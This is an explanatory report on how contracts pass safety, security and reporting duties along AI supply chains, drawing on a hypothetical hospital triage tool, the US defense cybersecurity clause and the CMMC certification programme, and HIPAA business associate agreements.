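# Passing AI safety duties from model developers to fine-tuners and deployers

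## How AI supply chains work and what a flow-down clause does

An AI supply chain is the series of organisations that produce and use an AI system. A hospital that buys an AI product often buys it from a firm that did not train the underlying model, and that firm may rent the model from a cloud company that did not train it either. Any of these organisations can make the product less safe, so laws and contracts have to settle what duties each one has and to whom. The main contractual tool is the flow-down clause, which requires the firm that signs it to include the same clause in its contracts with the next firm in the chain. Construction firms use such clauses, and US defense contracts and contracts over US health data are two close precedents for AI.

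### The parties and what each can see

A developer trains the original general-purpose model, which sets its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. A host, usually a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and sells access. A fine-tuner trains the model further on its own data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. An integrator builds the model into a product, with or without retraining it, and a deployer puts the finished product to use. One firm may hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The terms also vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the firm that adapts a model its deployer, whereas the EU AI Act reserves that word for the organisation that uses the finished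 system.

For example, a hospital might want triage software, which sorts patients by urgency. A developer trains a general-purpose language model and licenses it to a cloud company, the host. A health-software firm buys access from the host, fine-tunes the model on old triage records, and writes a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. It then sells the result to the hospital. Patients type in their symptoms, the model proposes a level of urgency, and a nurse decides. Three contracts link the four organisations: developer with host, host with software firm, and software firm with hospital. In a typical arrangement, the organisations' powers would divide roughly as follows.

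| Party | Controls | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original training data and weights; timing of new versions | Its own test results and the model's known faults | The triage records, the system prompt, what happens to patients |
| Host | Servers, storage of the weights, access | Requests and replies on its servers, if its contracts let it look | The original training data; what the nurse does |
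| Health-software firm | Fine-tuning data, system prompt, filters, screen design | Its own tests; whatever user logs the hospital agrees to share | The original training data and, often, the weights |
| Hospital | Who uses the tool, and for what | Patients, nurses' decisions, outcomes | Nearly everything behind the screen |

Neumann and Singh (2026) write in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an actor can usually see and control only the components it manages itself. Knowledge of risk is similarly divided. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' limitations but not the eventual uses, while users understand the use but may not know about faults that someone upstream has already found. The developer in the example might know that its model becomes too reassuring in long conversations, but commercial confidentiality can keep this from the nurses,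 who would want to know.

The non-profit Partnership on AI says in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that a host that runs models on its own platform may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. How much the model's developer controls depends on how it supplies the model. According to Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a developer that answers queries through a limited interface can block uses technically as well as forbid them, while one that hands over the underlying model for the customer to train knows less and controls less. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, there may be nobody upstream monitoring use.

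Fine-tuning makes the companies' roles even harder to separate. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production, in which the upstream provider supplies the base model and the computing infrastructure and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. The triage model is therefore the work of both companies, and the software firm that chose the training records may never hold a copy of the resulting weights.

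### Privity and the mechanics of flow-down

Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. The hospital has a contractual claim against the software firm but not against the host or the developer, whose names might not appear in anything the hospital has signed. If the hospital wants the host to promise to protect patients' messages, it has to ask the software firm to obtain that promise.

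Suppose the hospital wants to be told of any unauthorised access to those messages within 72 hours of anyone in the chain discovering it. It writes that duty into its contract with the software firm. The duty is not much use on its own, because the software firm can report only what it knows and the intrusion may happen on the host's servers. The hospital therefore adds that the software firm must put an equivalent duty into its contract with any supplier that handles the messages, and must require that supplier to do the same with its own suppliers. This addition makes the term a flow-down clause. If suppliers did not have to pass the duty on, it would bind the host but not the host's own suppliers.

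The software firm now drafts its contract with the host. The quick method is incorporation by reference, a statement that the lower contract includes the terms of the upper one. Holland & Hart's *Flow-Down Clauses*, a law firm's guide, says flow-down clauses work this way. But terms copied unchanged may not fit the lower contract. In US government work, as the advisory firm Baker Tilly's *What is the low down on the flow down* explains, phrases such as "the contracting officer must" mean nothing in a subcontract to which the government is not a party. A careful drafter changes the names, so that the host reports to the software firm, and shortens the deadline. If the host took the full 72 hours, the software firm would have no time left, whereas a 24-hour limit for the host leaves the firm 48. The host and the developer need a similar clause with a still shorter limit if the developer's staff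 can read the messages. If they cannot, the duty can stop at the host.

In a flow-down clause, "down" means away from whoever first imposes the duty, and tiers are numbered from that party. For the hospital's reporting clause, the software firm is the first tier, the host the second and the developer the third. A developer's usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses, flows the opposite way and ends at the hospital. Buyers can enforce their terms by stopping payment, while developers and hosts can enforce theirs by switching the model off.

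Other contract terms help enforce the promise. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and Business Law Today (2024), an American Bar Association publication, recommends that AI buyers obtain one alongside warranties about how the system performs. An audit right lets the customer inspect the supplier's records and practices. Privity limits this right too, so the hospital's right to audit the software firm does not extend to the host unless the software firm has obtained a matching right and can use it on the hospital's behalf. An attestation is a firm's signed statement, without outside checking, that it meets a requirement. It takes little effort and proves little when signed, but a false one may later support a legal claim.

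Termination is the last resort. Courts may enforce it even when it is harsh on a lower tier. In *Aspic v. ECC*, a 2019 dispute over two subcontracts that a US Army contractor had ended early, a federal appeals court held that the terms of a freely negotiated subcontract still apply when they hurt one side, as Venable's *Prime Contractor Breathes Sigh of Relief on Flow-Down Clause Enforcement* (2019) reports. But a software firm that terminates its contract with its host may also lose its product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another.

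If the host leaks the messages and tells nobody, the hospital can sue the software firm, which is liable if its promise covered its suppliers, even though its own staff did nothing wrong. The software firm can then sue the host, but if it left the clause out of the host's contract, it may pay the hospital and recover nothing. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the hospital may have a valid claim but no way to collect, even though the host that caused the loss is solvent. US federal contracting works the same way. According to JD Supra's *Flow-Down Clauses*, the government looks only to the prime contractor, the firm that signed with it directly, and that firm bears the risk of any clause it failed to pass down.

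Contracting parties have ways round privity. In the US, they can name a third party as a beneficiary of the contract, and in England a 1999 statute lets third parties enforce terms made for their benefit. Builders also use collateral warranties, short side contracts in which an architect, for instance, takes on duties directly to a building's eventual owner. A host could sign one with the hospital, though a host with thousands of customers has little reason to. The patient has no contract with any of the suppliers and would have to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, which doesn't require one.

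### Security, conduct and alignment duties

The reporting clause is an example of a security duty, a duty to protect data, model weights and access. Auditors know how to check such duties. They can read access records, inspect encryption settings and try to break in, and their findings are reasonable evidence about the following months too. A third-party assessment, done by an independent assessor, can satisfy many customers at once. The audit clause that National Law Review recommends for AI contracts accordingly covers security and data processing, and leaves model updates and safety incidents for the vendor to disclose.

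A conduct duty concerns what a system may be used for and how its user must behave. In the example, a nurse must review every proposed urgency level before the hospital acts on it. Almost all the evidence of compliance is in the hospital. The host's logs would record the model's answer of "not urgent" at 3.14 in the morning, but not whether anyone read the patient's message. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk of people in this position approving the machine's suggestions without properly checking them. Detecting this requires comparing the proposals with the nurses' decisions and the time each one took. A nurse who approves two hundred proposals in a row, at two seconds each, is not reviewing them. A developer three contracts away is badly placed to make this comparison, and Brown warns that even a developer dealing directly with its customer may lack the resources to monitor and enforce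 the agreed uses.

An alignment duty is a duty to keep a model's own behaviour within tested bounds and to retest it after changes. Say the software firm promises that the model will rate the symptoms of a heart attack as an emergency in at least 99 of 100 test conversations, and that it will repeat the test after every round of fine-tuning, every change of prompt and every new version from the developer. Repeating the test matters because retraining can weaken safety behaviour that the developer built in. The size of the test also matters, because a model that actually catches only 97 cases in 100 would still pass about one time in five.

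Medical regulators have begun to consider what such checking might involve. In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper's methods for monitoring these devices once they are on the market include periodic re-testing against fixed thresholds, clinician review of samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance.

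Attestation is weaker here than for security because a firm can attest only to what it knows. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several firms' components interact. Neumann and Singh illustrate the second possibility with a hypothetical workplace chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal report in the company's files, though each component arguably did its job. Similarly, all four organisations in the triage chain could sign true statements about their own parts and the assembled tool could still fail.

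The test therefore has to cover the finished system, and the software firm has to learn when anything upstream changes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can affect what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. An alignment duty is hard for the software firm to meet unless the developer or host has a duty to notify it of changes.

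### The firm in the middle

The software firm often cannot get that notice. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls the software firm's position the "squeezed middle". Customers make strict demands about privacy, data use and intellectual property, but the software firm may be unable to get equivalent terms from the model provider, or even enough information to answer its customers' questions.

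Data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts, suggest how wide the gap can be. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of the AI vendors' contracts in the sample promised compliance with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary online software contracts. 17% of the AI contracts contained a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts. Most contracts in both groups capped the vendor's liability (88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the software contracts). Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, and the sample covers AI vendors in general, so it may include firms in the middle of the supply chain as well as developers.

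Developers' standard terms also pass responsibility to users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes OpenAI's requirement that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane (2026) examined six generative AI services from the standpoint of an EU consumer and found that all six disclaimed assurances about quality and suitability, whether paid or free. Business customers can sometimes get better terms.

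Suppose the hospital requires the software firm to indemnify it for up to $10 million, but the host's contract with the firm caps the host's liability at one year's fees, $300,000. If a fault in the underlying model then costs the hospital $4 million, the firm must pay all of it and can recover at most $300,000 from the host. The firm loses at least $3.7 million because of a fault it could neither see nor repair.

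Developers have reasons to cap their liability. They do not know what each customer will do with the model, and according to Mack, vendors contend that its probabilistic output makes rigid warranties hard to enforce. Brown adds that a single error in a foundation model can reach every product built on it, and a developer that had indemnified all its customers would then face all their claims together. This is a fair reason to limit the sums at stake, but not to withhold notice of a new version, which takes the developer little effort to give and which the software firm needs in order to re-test.

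The terms the software firm can get depend largely on its size. Upstream suppliers are often larger, and Brown expects small firms to have little room to negotiate. Some can pay for better terms, since IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that more expensive enterprise plans may carry higher liability caps. Another compromise is a "supercap", which National Law Review describes as a multiple of the general cap that applies to particular harms such as data breaches. If a supercap of five times the fees covered the fault in the example, the software firm's share would fall from $3.7 million to $2.5 million. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers now press for performance warranties and audit rights, that vendors resist some of these demands, and that the balance between them is slowly shifting.

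Regulation can put more pressure on the software firm. If the triage tool counts as a medical device, the firm is its manufacturer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. The agency has asked for views on contracts and technical controls that would help manufacturers detect changes to a third-party model. It has also suggested a "master file", through which a developer could give the FDA confidential information about its model for device makers to cite in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the idea resembles one the FDA uses for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule might not want to share its ingredients. Filing would be voluntary and would not give the software firm any promise it could enforce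 against the developer.

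## The US defense cybersecurity clause

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many of these companies hold sensitive but unclassified drawings, specifications or software, and some work several contracts away from DoD. To protect this information, DoD uses a flow-down clause, 252.204-7012 in its purchasing regulations (the DFARS). Contractors have had to meet the clause's security standard since the end of 2017, so there is now a long record of which parts work at the lower tiers.

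### What the clause requires and when it applies

A firm's duties depend on what information it holds. Under the current *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), "covered defense information" includes unclassified technical information with a military or space use, if there are controls on who may see or copy it, and other types of information that a federal registry lists as needing protection. In addition, either DoD must have identified the information and supplied it for the contract, or the contractor must have collected, produced, received or stored it while doing the contract work. A controlled drawing of a missile fin counts if DoD sends it with a label. The stress calculations that the contractor's engineers make from the drawing can count too, even if nobody has labelled them.

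A firm with such information on its own computers must meet Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard has 110 security requirements, often called controls, including rules on how users log in, what each user can open, how the firm handles storage media and how it responds to an intrusion. A firm can ask DoD's chief information officer to excuse it from a requirement that does not apply, or to accept an equally effective substitute.

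A firm that keeps the information with an outside cloud company must "require and ensure" that the cloud company meets security requirements equivalent to the government's "Moderate" baseline for cloud services and follows the clause's rules on reporting and investigating incidents.

Paragraph (m) makes this a flow-down clause. The contractor must include the whole clause, including paragraph (m), "without alteration, except to identify the parties", in every subcontract that will involve covered defense information or services that DoD has designated as critical for moving or supplying its forces. DoD worded the clause to make sense at any tier, with phrases such as "the prime Contractor (or next higher-tier subcontractor)". The fixed wording also protects firms in the middle of the chain. They owe their customers the same security duties that their suppliers owe them, and they have no authority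 to grant weaker terms, even if a large supplier insists.

A contractor passes the clause on only to subcontractors that need covered defense information. The contractor decides whether the information a subcontractor needs is still covered, and if necessary consults the contracting officer, who handles the contract for DoD. For example, if the contractor uses a controlled drawing to order ordinary steel bolts but does not share the controlled information, the bolt maker does not need the clause. DoD also omits the clause from contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf goods.

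### An incident at the third tier

Suppose the Army hires a prime contractor to build a surveillance drone. The prime contractor, the first tier, buys the landing gear from a second-tier firm. That firm sends a controlled drawing of one bracket to a machine shop with 40 employees, the third tier. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the shop's office manager discovers that someone has logged in from abroad and copied the folder containing the drawing.

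The shop must investigate which computers, accounts and files the intruder reached. It must also report the incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it, which means by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Reports go through a DoD website that requires a DoD-approved digital certificate, and a shop that has never applied for one may lose part of the 72 hours getting it. If the shop isolates any malicious software, it must send the software to the DoD Cyber Crime Center. It must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report and give DoD whatever access it needs for a forensic analysis.

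DoD's system automatically assigns the report a number. According to *Subpart 204.73*, the part of the regulations that accompanies the clause, the shop gives this number to the landing-gear firm, which gives it to the prime contractor. The clause does not require the shop to send the report to either company. The prime contractor therefore learns that a supplier has had an incident, but may not learn which drawings the intruder took unless its own contract terms require the landing-gear firm to find out.

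Contractors at every tier report directly to DoD within the same 72 hours. This avoids the staggered deadlines of the hospital example and prevents a prime contractor from holding back bad news about its supplier. (The government's later contract clause for language models also requires notice within 72 hours.) The regulations remove one reason not to report, since DoD officials may not treat a report by itself as evidence of inadequate security.

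The arrangement still depends on the shop keeping a promise it made to the landing-gear firm, not to DoD. If the shop says nothing, the landing-gear firm can sue for breach of contract only if it finds out. US health data law deals with this by making lower-tier companies directly liable to the regulator.

### Why self-assessment failed

By signing the contract, a firm promised to meet the 110 requirements, but for the clause's first few years DoD had no routine way to check whether the firm met them.

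In 2019 DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), the Secretary of Defense had requested the audit, and contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts that the auditors could evaluate. According to the trade publication Inside Defense, they found that contractors did not consistently use required measures such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They also found that the military services and defense agencies had no process for checking whether contractors used these measures. Nine firms are too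 few to estimate how common the failures were across the industry, but the finding about DoD's own processes does not depend on the sample size.

DoD rules that took effect on November 30, 2020, required contractors to score themselves against the standard and post the result in a DoD database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A firm that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. It loses five, three or one points for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do, and the lowest possible score is −203. Under the procedure in Subpart 204.73, a contracting officer had to verify before awarding a contract that the firm had posted a score, normally no more than three years old. The procedure did not require the officer to verify that the score was correct, and it set no pass mark.

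Contracts that predated the scoring rules were another gap. After auditing research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that weaknesses like the ones it had found could go undetected without a framework for assessing existing contractors. It recommended that contracting officers use their authority to assess firms with these older contracts.

The case of MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows how wrong a self-reported score could be. In January 2021 the firm reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the firm that its score was actually −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. Both scores are among the facts that MORSECORP admitted when it settled with the government,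 according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

MORSECORP also failed to pass the duty down to the outside company that hosted its email from January 2018 to September 2022. It did not make sure that this company met the cloud security requirements or the rules on incidents. DoD could not have learned this from MORSECORP's near-perfect score.

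The government pursued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, which penalises firms for knowingly making false claims for public money. It argued that MORSECORP's requests for payment were false because the firm knew it had not met the security terms of its Army and Air Force contracts. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, brought this suit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. His share of the $4.6 million settlement was $851,000.

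*For Better or MORSE* (Kanu, McLaughlin et al., 2025) calls this the first such settlement based on a defense contractor's failure to re-evaluate and promptly update its score. A contractor therefore takes a legal risk if it learns that its score is wrong and leaves it in place, even if it believed the score when filing it.

This kind of enforcement is rare, however. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSECORP case as the ninth settlement under a cybersecurity initiative that the Department of Justice announced in 2021, and the third about the NIST standard. The two largest settlements were for $11 million each. These sums may well worry contractors, but nine settlements are few for 200,000 suppliers. The MORSECORP case also began with an insider who was willing to sue, and a machine shop with 40 employees may not have a head of security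 who could do the same.

### Certification by outside assessors

DoD's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified after contractors complained about its cost and complexity. CMMC requires most firms to show that they meet existing security requirements before they can win a contract, without adding new ones. The programme has three levels, which GAO describes as follows.

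| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a government contract | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or, if the information is defense-related, an accredited assessor firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | DoD's own assessment centre, every three years |

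At Levels 2 and 3, the firm must also affirm every year that it still complies. DoD planned to introduce the levels in stages over 36 months. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and requires self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. In Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, firms would have needed an outside assessment to win Level 2 contracts involving defense-related information. Phase 3 would have added the government's Level 3 assessments in November 2027.

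CMMC has its own flow-down clause, numbered 252.204-7021. The final contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) also requires subcontractors to post their self-assessment results and affirmations of continuous compliance. Before awarding a subcontract, a contractor must check that the subcontractor has a current CMMC status at the level required for the shared information. In the drone example, the prime contractor checks the landing-gear firm, and the landing-gear firm checks the machine shop.

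This is an improvement on clause 7012, which has no equivalent step. But if the shop's status rests on a self-assessment, the landing-gear firm has confirmed only that an attestation exists, not whether it is true. Phase 2 would have supplied the missing evidence for the firms that hold defense-related information.

It would also have needed many assessors. By one widely quoted estimate, CMMC affects 338,000 entities, well above GAO's count of DoD's suppliers. Only some of them would need an outside assessment. The trade site ExecutiveGov says about 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, while Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, has spoken of more than 100,000.

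In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessor firms and 633 certified assessors. If 80,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, more than one every working day. Another 28 organisations were on their way to authorisation, and authorising them all would reduce the figure to about 220.

GAO found in March 2026 that DoD had not assessed or documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials replied that such factors were outside their control and that DoD could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and that using them often could defeat the programme's purpose.

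The assessors also need oversight, because outside assessment gives DoD better evidence than a contractor's word only if the assessors are competent and independent. The law firm Wiley's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* describes an inspector general's audit of how assessor firms gain authorisation. The auditors recommended stronger checks on assessors' credentials and a process for verifying, after authorisation, that the firms still qualify.

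### The suspension of Phase 2

DoD suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin. Davies and Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, argued that the programme was too expensive for small firms and would drive them out of defense work. Davies said that the coming phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Davies also said that the roughly 100 available assessor firms were too few for the more than 100,000 companies needing assessments. According to DoD's own report of the announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), Duffey presented the pause as a way to bring more start-ups and small manufacturers into defense production.

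The shortage of assessors was a good reason not to start in November. Davies's comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because contractors would have needed the certificate when they competed for new work, not all on the same day. But a firm that could not book an assessor in time would have lost contracts through no fault of its own, and small firms would probably have had the most trouble.

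Much of the $7 billion annual cost may come from meeting the requirements and documenting that work, rather than from the assessments. Spread over 100,000 companies, $7 billion comes to $70,000 each per year. GAO reports that DoD's estimates for a single assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. An outside assessment is valid for three years, so even the most expensive works out at about $39,000 a year. DefenseScoop notes that the main difficulty is often changing a firm's internal processes so that it can prove compliance, which is a real expense for a small firm.

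But contractors with covered information had already promised to meet the 110 requirements, and the suspension does not release them from that promise. If the suspension saves a firm much more than the assessor's fee and the paperwork, the firm was most likely not meeting the requirements before.

Clause 7012, the NIST standard and the Phase 1 self-assessments all remain in force, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised its clients. It also told contractors to expect DoD to remove the outside assessment requirement from existing contracts. The DoD CIO website confirms that DoD will keep enforcing the standard, which it does through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* concludes that enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of self-assessments. The suspension returned DoD to relying on self-assessment, whose weaknesses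 had led it to create CMMC. However, firms now affirm their compliance every year, and the MORSECORP settlement makes reporting a false score riskier.

DoD also set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the group, with members from across the department, first met three days after the suspension. Holland & Knight (2026) lists seven questions that DoD put to contractors, including which security controls work best in practice and whether self-assessments improve security at all. DoD apparently had no settled answer to either question more than eight years after the NIST standard became compulsory. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, the department also wanted ideas for "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation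 capabilities". DoD may therefore continue to rely on attestation to some extent after the pause.

DoD received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. This support is weaker than it may sound because the respondents chose to take part, many presumably stood to save on compliance costs, and a substantial minority did not favour the pause. Assessor firms asked how DoD would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and Davies conceded that DoD still had to resolve this.

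Davies's best argument against the old design is that an assessment records a firm's security on one day. A firm may pass in March and misconfigure a server in April, and outsiders may not notice for three years. DoD wants more continuous checks. But a self-assessment also covers only one day, and the firm doing it has an interest in the result, so the argument supports better outside checks more than fewer outside checks.

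Katie Arrington, a former DoD chief information officer, argued against the pause in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), saying that DoD should improve the programme and that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessor firms, took a similar position. It told DoD that it would support changes to reduce unnecessary cost, duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations of the rules, but it defended private-sector assessment. Its role depends on the programme, so its defence carries less weight than its willingness to accept reforms.

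The pause also disadvantages firms that prepared early. They paid for assessments to win contracts after November, and will now compete against rivals that did not. Davies said this money was not wasted, because it had improved national security. That may be true, but it gives firms little reason to prepare early the next time DoD sets a deadline.

Two industry surveys of contractors' readiness, published in August by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, appear to support the critics. Kovacs (2026) summarises the result in the title *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*. The surveys are weak evidence because both companies sell security and compliance services to contractors, and so benefit if contractors think they are unprepared. The inspector general's audits and the MORSECORP admissions are better grounds for doubting contractors' own assessments.

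In July, neither Davies nor Duffey ruled out cancelling CMMC. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Which parts have worked

The uniform text has worked well. A machine shop that supplies five prime contractors receives the same clause from each and can meet it with one set of security measures. If each prime contractor had drafted its own terms, the shop would have had five definitions of an incident and perhaps five deadlines. DoD could also suspend outside assessments without anyone renegotiating the underlying duty at each tier.

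A fixed standard has similar advantages, though DoD had to intervene to keep this one fixed. Clause 7012 refers to whichever version of the NIST standard is in effect when DoD invites bids. NIST issued a third revision in May 2024, which would have given contractors different requirements depending on the date of each contract. DoD told them to keep to Revision 2, as ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains. This kept the requirements the same for every tier, but they date from 2020. Assessor training also depends on the version of the standard, and officials told GAO that updating the training and examinations for a new version could take up to a year.

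A single list also suits some organisations better than others. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked DoD for more flexible requirements and more access to its compliance experts. Davies described a different limitation, that CMMC protects data but does nothing to help a manufacturer keep its production line running during an attack. The clause was unlikely to help with that, because its duties attach to information rather than machinery.

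Tying the duty to the information is still a sensible way to decide which suppliers it covers. It spares suppliers that never see anything sensitive, and it does not exempt a firm merely for being small or distant from DoD. But somebody has to recognise the information. Harper reports that contractors complained about DoD's inconsistent marking of controlled information and asked for disciplined marking and clear guidance on common types of data. If DoD marks too much, the bolt maker pays for security it does not need. If the landing-gear firm receives a sensitive drawing without a label, it may send the drawing to the machine shop without the clause. DoD, at the top of the chain, is largely responsible for this problem, and better assessments of the machine shop would not correct it.

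Verification of compliance has not worked at the lower tiers. Neither DoD nor the prime contractor has a contract with the machine shop. The landing-gear firm can check the shop's CMMC status, but these rules do not require it to inspect the shop's computers. Unless the landing-gear firm negotiates a right to audit the shop, or DoD chooses the shop for one of its own assessments, nobody above the shop can tell whether its reported score of 104 is accurate or should be −142.

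## Health data contracts under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US federal law on the privacy and security of medical records. Like the defense clause, its rules attach duties to information and require each company to pass those duties to the next by contract. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces these rules through its Office for Civil Rights, can also penalise companies at the lower tiers directly, which DoD's clause does not provide for.

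### The chain of contracts

HIPAA's rules apply first to "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and hospitals and other providers that bill electronically. A company that handles identifiable patient information on a covered entity's behalf, such as a billing firm, is a "business associate". If the billing firm hires another company to store the bills, that subcontractor is also a business associate, even if its staff never look at them. A bank that only processes a patient's payment is exempt.

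Under Section 164.502(e), a hospital may share patient information with a business associate only if it obtains "satisfactory assurance" that the associate will protect the information. The business associate must obtain the same assurance from its own subcontractors, but the hospital does not have to, according to the text reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Section 164.308(b) repeats these rules for electronic records. Sections 164.504(e) and 164.314(a) list what the contract, known as a business associate agreement, must contain.

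The agreement must state what the business associate may do with the information. The business associate must promise to do nothing else with it, to use appropriate safeguards, and to report any use the agreement does not allow. It must also help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records, let HHS inspect its books, and return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible. The flow-down term in paragraph (D) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 164.504* (2018) requires subcontractors to agree to "the same restrictions and conditions". For electronic records, the business associate must also report every security incident it becomes aware of, and FindLaw's copy of section 164.314 applies the same reporting requirement between business associates and their subcontractors.

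HHS prescribes what these contracts must contain but not their wording. Its sample language is optional, so a software firm with 200 hospital customers may have signed 200 different agreements. DoD's suppliers avoid this problem because every tier receives the same text.

A subcontract cannot permit more than the contract above it. HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) gives the example of a hospital whose agreement does not allow its contractor to de-identify records, which means removing the details that could reveal whose they are. The contractor then cannot let a subcontractor de-identify them, and the subcontractor cannot let its own subcontractor do so, although the hospital itself might have been free to. The contractor holds the records only for the hospital's purposes, so it has no wider permission to pass on.

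Each company may add restrictions, so permissions can only stay the same or shrink as the records pass from one company to the next. This matters for AI because de-identified records are useful training data. A software firm that wants to train its next product on a hospital's records has to get permission in the hospital's agreement, because the firm's contract with its cloud company cannot grant that permission.

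### How notice of a breach travels back up

A subcontractor that discovers a breach notifies the company that hired it. That company notifies the one above, and so on until the news reaches the hospital or insurer, which must tell the patients. Each must give notice without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the company would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence, even if the company actually learned of it later.

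If two business associates stand between the breach and the hospital, and each organisation takes the full 60 days, patients could wait 180 days to be told. The delay is shorter if a business associate is legally the hospital's agent, roughly a company whose work the hospital has the right to direct. The hospital is then treated as knowing whatever its agent knows, so its own 60 days start as soon as the agent discovers the breach. HHS encourages the parties to settle these timings in their agreements, and many hospitals would be wise to insist on deadlines of days instead of months.

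A business associate must also identify the affected patients as far as it can, but it must not delay the first notice to do so. HHS gives the example of a storage company that loses several boxes of a hospital's paper records and doesn't know which patients they cover. The company should report the loss immediately, because the hospital may be better able to identify the patients.

The hospital or insurer at the top of the contract chain normally reports breaches to HHS, whereas a defense subcontractor reports directly to DoD. The hospital or insurer must report a breach affecting 500 or more people at the same time as it notifies patients. It records smaller breaches in a log that it sends to HHS once a year.

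### Direct liability for lower tiers

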